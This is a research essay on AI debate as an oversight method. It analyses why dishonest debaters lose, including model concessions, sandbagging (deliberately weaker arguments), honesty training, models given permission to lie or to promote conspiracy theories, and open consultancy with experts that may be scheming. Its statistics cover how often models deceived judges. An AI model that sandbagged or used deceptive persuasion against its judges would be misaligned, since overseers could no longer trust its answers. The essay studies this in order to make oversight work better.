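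In a hypothetical set of 100 debates, the honest side wins 84. Researchers read the other 16 and find that the honest debater missed good evidence in seven, so correcting those mistakes could raise judge accuracy to 91% at most. If the dishonest debater also overlooked a promising line of argument in 40 of the 84 honest victories, and would have won half of those debates by using it, a better dishonest debater would have reduced accuracy to 64%. Because the researchers read only the debates that the honest side lost, their analysis can't show how much better the dishonest side could have done.

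One of the transcripts that Michael and colleagues published may contain such a mistake. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats, and the false one is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. After the opening speeches, the judge gave the false answer a 70% probability. The honest debater then argued that Pashkov had framed the Cubans, and later quoted a line in which he leaves one of their invoices in a stolen car. The judge had asked the dishonest debater for more of the sale scene. The dishonest debater quoted lines in which Pashkov slips the invoice into his pocket, but offered no other explanation for it. The judge ended at 99% for the correct answer and remarked that the dishonest debater had not contested the evidence.

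Perhaps no reply would have worked, but the dishonest debater had been ahead and finished by confirming part of the opponent's story. Michael and colleagues chose this question to illustrate the advantage of debate over consultancy, in which a dishonest human consultant succeeded with the same false answer, so the transcript doesn't show how common such lapses were. The error analysis also excludes this debate because the verdict was correct.

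This is why Michael and colleagues warn about missed strategies and early surrender. Mistakes by the dishonest side may account for part of the 84%. Reading the debates that the honest side won would not fully solve this problem. A researcher can fairly easily recognise what an honest debater left out, because the missing passage is in the story. To recognise what a dishonest debater left out, the researcher has to invent a better lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it. Michael and colleagues think debaters need much stronger pressure to find winning strategies, which may be practical only with AI systems that debate well.

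The same selection may have affected how the participants learned. They met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong and how to do better, which would have taught honest debaters and judges more than dishonest debaters. The effect on the human debates was probably small, because the participants were already experienced at those when regular meetings began, and they spent most of the time on consultancy and AI debaters.

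There is some evidence that the dishonest side's position did not settle the outcome in advance, and that an honest win could have been a loss with other people taking part. Several questions had more than one debate, with different participants. If some false answers were easy to defend and others hopeless, debates on the same question should usually have ended the same way. But verdicts varied about as much within a question as across the whole collection (a variance of 0.15 against 0.13). This evidence is only suggestive, because there were few repeats and changes of judge also add variation.

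In surveys after each debate, both debaters also rated how good the story's evidence was for each side and, separately, how well each side had used it. The first rating is about the position and the second is about skill. The surveys cover honest victories as well as defeats, so using them to analyze all 154 debates would give a fairer count than analyzing only the 24 defeats. This analysis would still miss strong lies that neither debater thought of.

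The random sample that Parrish and colleagues rated also avoids the selection problem, and it showed only a modest deficit on the dishonest side. But those writers produced one short text each time, and nobody questioned them. Giving up too easily is a danger in a long exchange, where a dishonest debater can see the judge's confidence fall after every round.

### Practice, pay, speed and length

The strength of a "skilled human" depends on conditions that debate experiments have hardly varied. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) varied many of them in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study of persuasion without an opponent. A persuader and a member of the public exchanged text messages about a British policy, typically for about 14 minutes. The researchers measured how far the person's agreement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had chatted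 about something non-political.

| Persuaders | Base pay per hour | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 |
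| The same debaters after coaching (43 of 56 returned) | £30 | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours of paid preparation, 7 hours of live practice | 9.7 |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and had competed for 8.9 years on average. Every group except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation. The elite debaters had chosen the policies that all these groups argued for.

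The best-prepared people were about twice as persuasive as the random ones, but the table cannot show why, because talent, practice and incentives changed together. Pay alone does not explain the ranking. The canvassers had by far the highest hourly rate and a median of about 10,000 past conversations, yet they did no better than laypeople who had won their places in a tournament. Individuals within a group also differed little, with an estimated standard deviation between persuaders of only about 0.7 points.

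Coaching allows a cleaner comparison, because the same debaters took part before and after. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how well each of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their estimated 1.0-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

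Speed and length mattered more. The AI models wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The unrestricted models beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the models to roughly human length and speed, the advantage disappeared. The restriction reduced the models' persuasiveness by 4.2 points, nearly as much as the gap between random laypeople and coached champions. The interface may also have hindered the human persuaders, since they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

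Debate experiments usually remove this inequality. In the New York University debates, both sides had the same character limit, and a fast writer gained nothing by finishing first. Those rules do not equalise reading, practice or talent. Some of the university's debaters may have had only a year of competitive experience, far less than the champions in the 2026 study, although they had months to get used to the game. Neither group necessarily shows the limit of what a human debater can do.

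Applying the 2026 numbers to debate would also be unwise. The study could not compare honest with dishonest persuasion because the policies had no correct answer, and there was no opponent or judge's verdict. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, calls such set-ups contrived and doubts that the AI advantage extends to persuasion in the wider world.

The lack of an opponent matters most for dishonest arguments. Across the groups and models, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people were largely unable to tell which claims were false. An unopposed persuader therefore loses little by being wrong. In a debate, the opponent can attack each false claim, so a dishonest debater who persuades by making many claims may be easier to refute than one who makes only a few.

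## Models that argue badly for wrong answers

The human debaters and consultants in these studies defended wrong answers when researchers asked them to. Language models, which have replaced people as debaters in most later experiments, often defend them badly or not at all.

A model can argue badly in several ways. It can refuse to write the speech, or write one that concedes the point. It can try hard and still argue poorly, for example by picking weak quotations or ignoring the opponent's best argument. It can also deliberately give the judge a worse argument than it could have written. Researchers call this sandbagging when a model does it on a test of its abilities.

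Judges are more accurate when the dishonest debater argues poorly, concedes or holds back, but not all of these behaviors would last. Poor arguing should become less common as models become more capable. Conceding and holding back depend on training and instructions, so they could disappear as soon as a developer changed either one. Debate is also most necessary for a model whose goal is to make the judge believe something false, and such a model would not concede or hold back.

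### Telling these behaviours apart

Researchers can count concessions and refusals because both are visible in the transcript. A speech that nominally defends the assigned answer but lists reasons to doubt it is a borderline case.

A lack of skill and holding back can produce identical speeches, so a researcher has to change something and see whether the speeches improve. A model that lacks skill should do better with help, such as more drafts or a tool for finding passages. It should also argue poorly for correct answers. A model that is holding back should argue better after changes that offer no help, such as giving it permission to mislead or telling it, falsely, that the answer key lists its answer as correct. The story and the opponent would stay the same, so any improvement would have to come from greater willingness.

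Many debaters also write notes that the judge never sees. If the notes contain a strong quotation for the wrong answer and the speech omits it, the model may be holding back. If the notes omit it too, the model probably missed it. This evidence is weaker, because a debater may leave a quotation out for tactical reasons, and the notes may not record everything that shaped the speech.

### Concessions in debates about stories

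Khan and colleagues found that their debaters and consultants often conceded when arguing for the incorrect answer, even when explicitly told not to. They call this a "self-defeating bias" and attribute it to training with human feedback, which promotes honesty. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by comparing debaters with and without this training.

Khan and colleagues made concessions less common by using the best distractor as the wrong answer, but this did not end them, so they also revised the prompts many times. They added a message, written as if by the debater, that confirmed which answer it had to defend. This noticeably reduced concessions by Claude 2.1 but had less effect on GPT-4-Turbo. They also required consultants to restate their side and the importance of not conceding in their private notes. The results were fragile. Rewording a small part of the consultant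 prompt caused concessions on an extra 3% of all questions, and some improvements for Claude models did not carry over to GPT models.

Concessions were more common when a second model criticised each draft. The critic could ask for evidence that did not exist for a false answer, and the debater would concede. Khan and colleagues therefore told critics to help build a case even without supporting quotations, and told debaters they could ignore criticism that would undermine their argument. Claude 2.1 occasionally refused on ethical grounds to revise its argument, so the researchers used the unrevised draft.

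Researchers at one point gave the incorrect debater its own prompt, with tips on how to deceive. Judge accuracy went up, but usually because the debater had admitted to defending the incorrect answer, so the increase was not good evidence that debate withstands deliberate deception. The researchers then gave both debaters the same prompt apart from the assigned answer.

This is also why Khan and colleagues advise choosing prompts by Elo rating and not by judge accuracy. A concession raises accuracy, but it costs the debater the judge's vote and so lowers its rating. If the dishonest debater concedes in a share *c* of debates, and the judge is always right in those and right with frequency *a* in the others, overall accuracy is

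*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*.

With *a* at 70%, conceding in one debate out of five is enough to raise accuracy to 76%.

If the dishonest debater conceded every time, accuracy would be 100%. Khan and colleagues point out that such a protocol would be useless on questions where researchers have no answer key and the model doesn't know the answer. It would be of limited use even when the model does know, because the judge would be relying on the model to admit the truth, and debate is supposed to work when nobody can count on that.

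### Questions without a story

The remedies failed on other kinds of question. Khan and colleagues tried datasets such as MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, where defending a wrong answer often requires a wrong derivation. The debaters would insert a subtle error into a solution so that it reached the assigned answer, then acknowledge the error. No prompt the researchers tried stopped this.

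A debater that can plant a subtle error has at least some of the skill needed to defend the wrong answer, but it won't leave the error for its opponent to find. Some wrong answers in these datasets, however, may be impossible to defend well, because a short exam question offers no ambiguous evidence. In that case, a better liar would also lose, and the judge's accuracy would not be due to the debater arguing badly.

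This raises a doubt about the truth advantage that Kenton and colleagues found on closed tasks, where judge and debaters have the same information. They included MMLU and school mathematics among these tasks, based their prompts on those of Khan and colleagues where possible, and generally used a random wrong answer instead of the most tempting one. These choices make concessions likely, although their debaters were mostly Gemini models, which may behave differently. Counting the concessions in the transcripts would show how much of the advantage came from debaters giving up.

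### GPT-4 compared with human liars

Michael and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people who were good at defending wrong answers. Besides their human debates, they ran 87 debates and 76 consultancies in which GPT-4 argued and people judged. Judges were right in 78% of these debates and 80% of these consultancies, so debate did not appear to make judges more accurate.

This is because debate is meant to protect judges from persuasive liars, and GPT-4 was not persuasive when it argued for wrong answers in the consultancies. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants deceived their judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

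Judges did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, which seems odd. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could catch it in a clumsy lie or get it to produce good arguments for the other side, and either was a strong clue. When GPT-4 was honest, judges got no such clue and could not rule out a lie they had not yet caught. The reversal may also be due to chance. The percentages fit 38 consultancies per side, with 33 correct verdicts when GPT-4 was dishonest and 28 when it was honest, and a difference of five is well within random variation. The gap between GPT-4 and the human liars is too large to dismiss as chance.

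Michael and colleagues offer several explanations for GPT-4's poor showing. It may have been worse than people at deception and argument, they may not have worked hard enough on its prompt, and its training to be helpful and honest may have contributed. Their data show that a general lack of skill was at least one cause. As a consultant, GPT-4 quoted 169 characters of new text per round, while people quoted 402. Repeats of earlier quotations made up 26% of what it quoted and 2% of what people quoted. In debates, judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for responding to its opponent and gave human debaters 2.5. These figures combine the honest and dishonest sides, so reluctance to lie cannot fully explain them.

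The Elo formula gives a rough estimate of how much of GPT-4's weakness was specific to lying. If the human consultancies were also evenly split between honest and dishonest consultants, judges were right about 88% of the time with honest human consultants. GPT-4 was then about 160 points less persuasive than people when arguing for the correct answer and about 260 points less persuasive when arguing for the incorrect one. Most of the 260-point gap would therefore come from GPT-4 being less persuasive in general. The remaining 100 points or so could reflect a particular difficulty with arguing for falsehoods, but with so few consultancies, that difference could also be random.

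The experiments of Khan and colleagues, which began a few months later, suggest that GPT-4 could have argued more effectively for wrong answers. They used GPT-4-Turbo, heavily revised prompts and 16 drafts per speech. Human judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, and in 74% of those errors the judge had failed to extract key evidence from an incorrect consultant. Since about half the consultants had the incorrect answer, roughly a third or more of the dishonest ones succeeded. That is much closer to the human rate of 40% than to GPT-4's 13%. The judges and the model were different, so we can't attribute the whole increase to better prompts and extra drafts. Still, a model from the same family, also trained with human feedback, could hide evidence from a questioner quite effectively.

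### More drafts for consultants

In experiments by Khan and colleagues, extra drafts helped consultants more when they argued for the incorrect answer, which narrowed the gap between the two sides and lowered judge accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo scored the drafts without having seen the story.

The size of the remaining gap follows from the accuracy figures. Let *w*₁ be the share of consultancies that the consultant wins with the correct answer and *w*₂ the share it wins with the incorrect one. Judge accuracy in consultancy is then

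½ + (*w*₁ − *w*₂)/2.

With 16 drafts, model judges were 54% accurate, so the consultant won only 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Human judges were 78% accurate, which implies a gap of 56 points, so the same consultants were much worse at persuading people of wrong answers. One likely reason is that GPT-4-Turbo both scored the drafts and acted as a judge, so the selection favoured drafts that would persuade that model.

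If Khan and colleagues are right that human feedback had left the false arguments underdeveloped, choosing among several drafts may have let the models use deceptive approaches that rarely appeared in a first draft. Some of the dishonest models' weakness would then be easy to remove, because picking the best draft requires no new training.

There are at least two other explanations that don't involve honesty training. One is that the correct side had less room to improve. If a consultant wins 90% of the time overall, the gap between its win rates with correct and wrong answers can be at most 20 points, because it can't win more than 100% of the time with the correct answer. Judge accuracy is then at most 60%. Any method that makes consultants more persuasive on both sides must eventually push accuracy towards 50%, even if the model initially lied as readily as it told the truth.

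The other explanation is that false arguments vary more in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 16 drafts is on average about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical one, so the side with more variable drafts gains more from picking the best one. Khan and colleagues found a wider spread of scores for incorrect answers, though in debaters, not consultants. Honesty training could produce such a spread if some drafts partly concede and others don't. But the spread could also arise without honesty training, because there are more ways to mislead than to be accurate, as Parrish and colleagues noted about human writers.

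In debate, extra drafts increased the truth advantage instead, perhaps because the scoring procedure favoured the honest side. The two debaters wrote each round's speeches simultaneously, so the opponent's next speech was not available to the scorer. It scored each draft beside a placeholder in which the opponent merely insisted that its own answer was better. This rewards arguments that look convincing when nobody contradicts them, which is what a consultant needs. A dishonest debater needs arguments that hold up against a reply, and the boldest false claim may score highest and then be refuted in the next round. A scorer that simulated the opponent's reply could help the dishonest side more.

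### What a helpful-only model could show

Researchers could test the honesty-training explanation directly with helpful-only models, which developers train to follow instructions but not to refuse or stay honest. Khan and colleagues expected these models to debate better on the datasets where prompting had failed.

The most informative comparison would use two versions of one model that differ only in honesty training. As before, let the truth advantage be *p* + *d*, where *p* comes from the strength of the true position and *d* from poor or half-hearted lying. Suppose the ordinary version has a truth advantage of 200 points and the helpful-only version has one of 80, while both argue equally well for correct answers. Honesty training would then account for about 120 points. The other 80 would be an upper limit on *p*, since some of them could come from a willing model lying poorly. If both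 versions had an advantage of 200 points, unwillingness caused by honesty training could not explain it, which would leave the strength of the true position and a lack of skill at lying as possible explanations.

A better design would have both versions argue for the wrong answers against the same honest debater, on the same questions. Any difference in judge accuracy would then come from the dishonest side. Running each version only against itself would not be enough, because the honest side might change too.

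Kenton and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that a model's willingness to defend an answer matters. When they let a consultant choose its own answer, the judge found it equally convincing whether the choice was right or wrong. A model can apparently argue well for a wrong answer that it picked itself, although such answers may also be the ones that look most plausible to everyone.

### Newer models and permission to lie

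A less drastic way to change a model's willingness is to give it permission to lie. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using several frontier models that still had their standard safeguards. The models talked to people and tried either to strengthen their belief in a conspiracy theory ("bunking") or to weaken it ("debunking").

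They found no consistent truth advantage. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in a conspiracy. People in the bunking group trusted AI more afterwards than people in the debunking group, and rated the model as more informative and collaborative. These results are evidence against the idea that honesty training leaves models unable to argue for falsehoods. At least for these models and this topic, an instruction that allowed lying was enough to get them to do so.

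When Costello and colleagues told a model to provide only accurate information, bunking (arguing for a conspiracy theory) became much less effective. A model that follows this instruction can still argue for the conspiracy, but only without false claims. The drop therefore suggests that much of the persuasion came from false claims, although the instruction may also have made the model argue less wholeheartedly. If false claims were responsible, an opponent in a debate could rebut them specifically.

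Unlike the other models, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies, even though it had permission to lie. If it refused in the same way as a dishonest debater, judges would be right almost every time, and researchers could learn nothing about debate from their accuracy. It might still defend a wrong answer about a science-fiction story, since developers have less reason to guard against that than against conspiracy theories.

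One result from Costello and colleagues does favour the truth. When participants wrote mock social media posts, debunking greatly improved the posts, while bunking had little effect. But a debate judge has to decide what to believe, not what to pass on, so the lack of a similar advantage in participants' beliefs is more relevant.

### Claude Opus 4.5 with and without an opponent

Carro and colleagues tested how a newer model defends false statements against an opponent. Their debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the topics were scientific and technological developments such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. The prompts repeatedly forbade them to concede or abandon the assigned statement, even if it conflicted with their knowledge.

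The published results include how many judges changed their minds in each direction, but do not separate consultancies by which statement the consultant defended. The table converts the published percentages into counts. The judges in the table had no assigned beliefs, unlike those in some of the study's other experiments.

| Protocol | Judge | Began right, switched to the false statement | Began wrong, switched to the true statement |
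|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | People | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Debate | People | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Consultancy | Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 of 162 (14%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Debate | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) |
| Debate | GPT-5.2 | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) |

In consultancy, people moved towards the false statement about as often as towards the true one, and ended at 48.75% accuracy. If half the consultants defended each statement, the formula for consultancy implies that Claude Opus 4.5 won 2.5 percentage points more often with false statements than with true ones. People's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, which suggests they did not think they were still guessing.

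With an opponent present, only 11% of the people who began with the right answer gave it up. Both protocols used the same model and banned it from conceding, so a general refusal to lie cannot explain why the dishonest side did so much worse when it had an opponent. The opponent's replies probably explain it. This is better evidence for debate than high accuracy alone, because the same model had misled people when nobody answered it.

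It does not show that the false arguments were as good as they could be. Someone who knows nothing about mirror-image molecules may accept a mediocre argument from a single confident expert but reject it once another expert replies. The groups were also small, and different people took part in the two protocols. Claude Opus 4.5 could still have been holding back somewhat.

The rows for AI judges are harder to interpret. These judges answered most questions correctly before the debate, and they were probably unsure about the ones they got wrong. If so, they would switch to the true statement more readily than to the false one even when both debaters argued equally well. Claude Sonnet 4 still lost more correct answers than it gained, because it started with many more correct answers than wrong ones.

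The rule that debaters had to keep to reasoning that fitted their side may also have handicapped the dishonest side, because every argument had to follow from a broad claim about the topic. In one debate, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research into such flights and later decided they were not viable. The rules required the dishonest debater to maintain that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft, so it could not take the shrewder approach of admitting that Concorde flew and disputing only what American officials concluded about it. The honest debater only had to point out that Concorde had carried paying passengers from 1976.

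## Arguing for a falsehood and lying

When Claude Opus 4.5 had to argue that nobody had developed a reliable supersonic aircraft, it almost certainly knew about Concorde, so it was lying. A model that misreads a story and sincerely defends the wrong answer is not lying, but debate researchers call both debaters dishonest. If dishonest debaters lose mainly because they are arguing against their own beliefs, debate may offer much less protection against a model that is sincerely wrong.

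*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement by someone who believes it to be false. In everyday usage, a lie usually also requires an intent to deceive. By that standard, a university debater who defends an assigned side may not be lying, since the judge knows that somebody had to defend it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) does not require the statement to be false, so someone who asserts a truth while believing it false has also lied.

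A debater can defend a false answer by quoting real passages selectively, without saying anything false. A debater with the true answer can also invent evidence for it. In the 2018 design, the judge votes against any debater caught in a lie. Michael and colleagues point out that if lies are easier to refute, this rule implies that the best debaters never lie. They relaxed the rule in their experiments, so a judge could catch a debater in a lie and still accept its answer.

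### Four combinations of truth and belief

Irving and colleagues argue that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but they mostly use "lie" to mean any false claim, whatever the speaker believes. The "liar" in their digit game is a search program that has no beliefs about the digit. In their example about prime numbers, Bob wins if Alice's count is wrong, whether she lied or miscounted. Alice states how many primes there are below some large number and how many of them fall in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They keep halving the range until Alice has made a false claim about a single number, which the judge can check.

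| Assigned answer | Debater's belief | What the debater is doing | What the 2018 claim predicts under best play |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Believes it | Arguing sincerely for the truth | It wins |
| True | Disbelieves it | Arguing insincerely for the truth | It wins, because the case for the answer is just as strong |
| False | Believes it | Making an honest mistake | It loses, because a refutation exists |
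| False | Disbelieves it | Lying | It loses, because a refutation exists |

On this reading, the claim's prediction does not depend on what the debater believes. Carro and colleagues interpret the claim as being about lying in the stricter sense, so their version does not apply to a debater who is honestly mistaken.

Whether a debater believes its own claim can still matter when debaters are imperfect. In the prime example, Bob has to know which half is wrong. Two copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so if Alice sincerely miscounts, Bob may miscount in the same way and have no objection to raise. But if Alice is lying, Bob, as a copy of her, knows the truth as well as she does. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which they expect would make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute. An honest mistake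 would not show up in the activations this way.

In self-play, a model with an opinion on the question argues sincerely on one side and insincerely on the other. Suppose the true position is worth *p* rating points and arguing for one's own belief is worth *s*. When the model believes the true answer, the honest debater's advantage is *p* + *s*. When the model believes the false answer, it is *p* − *s*. If the model is right on a share *k* of the questions, the average advantage is

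*p* + (2*k* − 1)*s*.

If *p* were 50 points and *s* were 150 (invented figures), the judge would be right on 76% of the questions where the model knows the answer and 36% of those where it is mistaken. If the model knew 95% of the answers, overall accuracy would be 74%, and nobody could tell from that number alone that the debates usually misled the judge on the remaining 5%. It is therefore important to know how large *s* is.

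### Debates about moral questions

Carro and colleagues tried to measure the effect of belief directly. They used questions without an official answer, so that a debater's belief would be the only difference between an "honest" and a "dishonest" side. They started with 300 questions, of which 250 were moral and causal scenarios and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. In a typical scenario, a personal trainer has to decide whether to claim more certifications than they have.

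The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered every question five times, in at most 50 words, and had to take a side. The researchers took its most common answer as its belief. They then paraphrased the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145.

Every pair of models debated all 145 questions, with three speeches of about 200 words per debater. In the simultaneous debates, each model argued both sides, and the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, saw the speeches in both orders. All four models had higher Elo ratings when arguing for what they believed than when arguing against it. In the debates where the models took turns, this gap was relatively small for both o3, the strongest debater, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two weakest, so the gap did not consistently shrink as skill increased. Consultants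 also won more often when they argued for their beliefs.

The researchers then gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for that model's belief and one against it. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, even though the models lost more often when they argued against their beliefs.

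Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support the 2018 claim. To explain the ratings from GPT-5-chat, they suggest that lying takes mental effort and often leads people to tell longer, more elaborate stories, which may look like better arguments. They say it is unclear whether this carries over to AI systems.

### A judge with its own opinion

Another of their findings suggests a simpler explanation. For each question, the judge gave 24 verdicts on simultaneous debates, and on average 84.5% of them favoured the same side. Coin tosses would give about 58%, because the measure counts whichever side won more often. Every model had argued both sides, so differences in the debaters' skill cannot explain why one side kept winning. Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

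The debaters probably shared the judge's beliefs. The researchers grouped the questions by the moral rule that the models put first, and found, for example, that the models consistently preferred obeying the law to keeping a promise. Almost any commercial chatbot would give the same answer to many of the questions, such as whether a court judge should take a bribe. When a model argued against its own belief on such a question, it was usually also arguing against the debate judge's opinion, and often for a position that is hard to defend.

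The judge's own opinion could account for the whole difference in ratings. Suppose all four debaters hold the same belief about each question, and the judge sides with that belief 84.5% of the time regardless of the arguments. Each model's rating would then be about 295 points higher when it argued for its belief, even if it argued equally well on both sides. The actual effect was probably smaller, because the judge may not always have favoured the side that the debaters believed. The judge also paid some attention to the debates, since o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash 80% of the time after each had argued both sides.

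A shared opinion would also explain the puzzle about quality. Arguing for the unpopular side may require more evidence and careful reasoning, and a judge who already disagrees can still reject the argument. GPT-5-chat probably shares the popular opinion too, which makes its preference for the opposing arguments more surprising. However, its ratings of relevance and clarity do not prove that the models argued equally well for both sides, because other qualities may be what persuades a judge.

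Irving and colleagues worried about this sort of judge in 2018. People tend to evaluate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat. In the moral debates, nobody can tell whether the judge's opinion helped the correct side, because the questions have no established answers.

A better test would keep the side and the judge fixed and change only the debater's belief. If o3 thinks a promise outweighs a minor law and GPT-4o disagrees, each could argue for keeping the promise against the same opponent. Averaging the results over many such questions and adjusting for the models' overall skill would give an estimate of *s*. The experiment needs questions on which the models disagree, and recording the judge's opinion before each debate would help. The 2025 results are compatible with both a large *s* and an *s* of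 zero.

### Letting the model choose its side

Two more recent protocols restore some of the freedom debaters had in the original design to choose their own answers. In open consultancy, the consultant picks the answer it will defend. In open debate, one debater, the protagonist, picks an answer, and the other has to defend the alternative. Models that defend wrong answers then mostly do so because they are mistaken, not because they were assigned those answers.

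*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposes the consultancy version as a way to use an expert model that may be scheming. In training, the expert picks a side and justifies it, and its reward is the probability a non-expert then assigns to that side being correct. After training, the expert's choice is the final answer. If true answers are easier to argue for, an expert trained to be convincing should choose them whatever its goals, so the method doesn't require sincerity. If true and false answers are equally easy to argue for, an expert that wants to mislead can give the wrong answer every time, whereas ordinary consultancy would still be right half the time.

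Roger argues that open consultancy can even beat debate. In one of his toy models, the convincingness of an argument is partly random. It follows a bell curve with mean *ε* for the true answer and −*ε* for the false one, and a standard deviation of *σ* for both. In a debate, the judge picks the truth when the true argument happens to be more convincing, which has probability

Φ(√2 *ε*/*σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *ε* is a tenth of *σ*, debate is right about 56% of the time. A consultant that cannot foresee the random part does best by always choosing the true answer, so open consultancy is right every time.

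The toy model assumes that hearing two arguments together does not change how convincing either of them is. Khan, who led the 2024 tournament study, objected in a reply to Roger. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept whichever one they saw. In a debate, the judge would compare them. Khan therefore saw no reason to assume that true answers are more convincing in consultancy, even if they are in debate. Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably work less well than debate for very capable AI systems, because how arguments interact often matters. But he thought it was unclear when this becomes important, and for which tasks.

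Another reply was that random assignment is useful as an experimental tool. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, so the score is a poor measure of the protocol. Random assignment starts the judge at even odds, which makes it easier to see how much the judge learns.

A model also does not always choose the side it believes. Carro and colleagues asked models to pick a side before a consultancy or a turn-by-turn debate. The models often switched from their earlier answer when the prompt described a judge whose personality conflicted with it, but rarely switched when the prompt did not mention the judge. A model trained to win in an open protocol might likewise learn to choose the side the judge already believes.

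### When the chosen answer is wrong

Kenton and colleagues tested both open protocols by reusing debates and consultancies with assigned sides. They first asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly. For open consultancy, they kept the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the direct one. For open debate, they treated the debater whose answer matched as the protagonist. The model was therefore never told it could choose a side, but it was defending the answer it gave when asked directly. That answer was correct for 88% of questions on extractive tasks, 84% on closed tasks and 71% on multimodal tasks, which combine text and images.

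Judges in open consultancy accepted right and wrong answers about equally often, so their accuracy was high when the consultant was right and low when it was wrong. For example, a judge who accepted 80% of answers in both cases (an invented figure) would be right on 80% of the questions the consultant got right and 20% of those it got wrong. On extractive tasks, that judge's overall accuracy would be 73%, lower than the 88% from always agreeing with the consultant.

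Judges were much more accurate in open debate than in open consultancy when the model's answer was wrong, and somewhat less accurate when it was right. On extractive tasks, where the model was usually right, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues still consider open debate more promising for training, because its judges are less likely to reward the model's mistakes.

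These results provide some evidence about the two middle rows of the table. When the protagonist was wrong, its opponent was a copy of the same model, defending a true answer that the model did not give when asked. Judges still did much better with this opponent than without one. This suggests that a debater can make a useful case for a truth it doesn't believe, as the 2018 claim requires. On closed tasks, though, some judges may have already known the answer, and the opponent may have only given them a reason to stick to it.

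Kenton and colleagues also found that judges were less accurate when the consultant defended a wrong answer it had chosen than when it defended one it had been assigned. This would be expected if sincerity made a falsehood more convincing, since on extractive tasks the model would have given only about 12% of the assigned wrong answers itself. The researchers suggest that judges did worse because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average, including for the judge. Both explanations could be true. Accuracy was similar for chosen and assigned correct answers, but little difference would be expected there, because the model believed most of the assigned ones too.

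Newer experiments show how a critic can expose an honest mistake. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal gave programming and logic problems to a proposer and a critic that were copies of the same model. In the three pairings where debate helped, it beat open consultancy by about 14 to 16 percentage points on macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Debate helped mainly by reducing the number of wrong solutions that judges accepted.

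One problem asked for a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposed program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the true minimum is 2*n* − 1. Without the critic, the judge checked the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic then explained the correct minimum and pointed out that the program fails to reject a total of 3 for three nodes, whose subtree sizes must add up to at least 5. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict. The program's author was presumably sincere, and the judge could recognize the error without anyone having to detect a lie.

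In another problem, the critic correctly noticed that a program failed for *n* = 0. The judge rejected the objection after listing a special case for zero that the program did not contain. The true objection failed here because the judge did not check it against the code.

### Finding out what a model believes

All this evidence depends on knowing what the debater believes. Kenton and colleagues relied on the answer the model gave when asked directly, which could be a guess. Carro and colleagues required consistent answers to repeated and reworded questions, but still call their method relatively weak. Consistency rules out some guesses, but training could also teach a model to give the same moral answer every time, whether or not it has anything like a belief.

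Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examined this difficulty in research on lie detectors. Testing a detector requires examples in which a model is definitely lying, but showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies they can already identify in some other way. The tests may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect, which matter most for safety.

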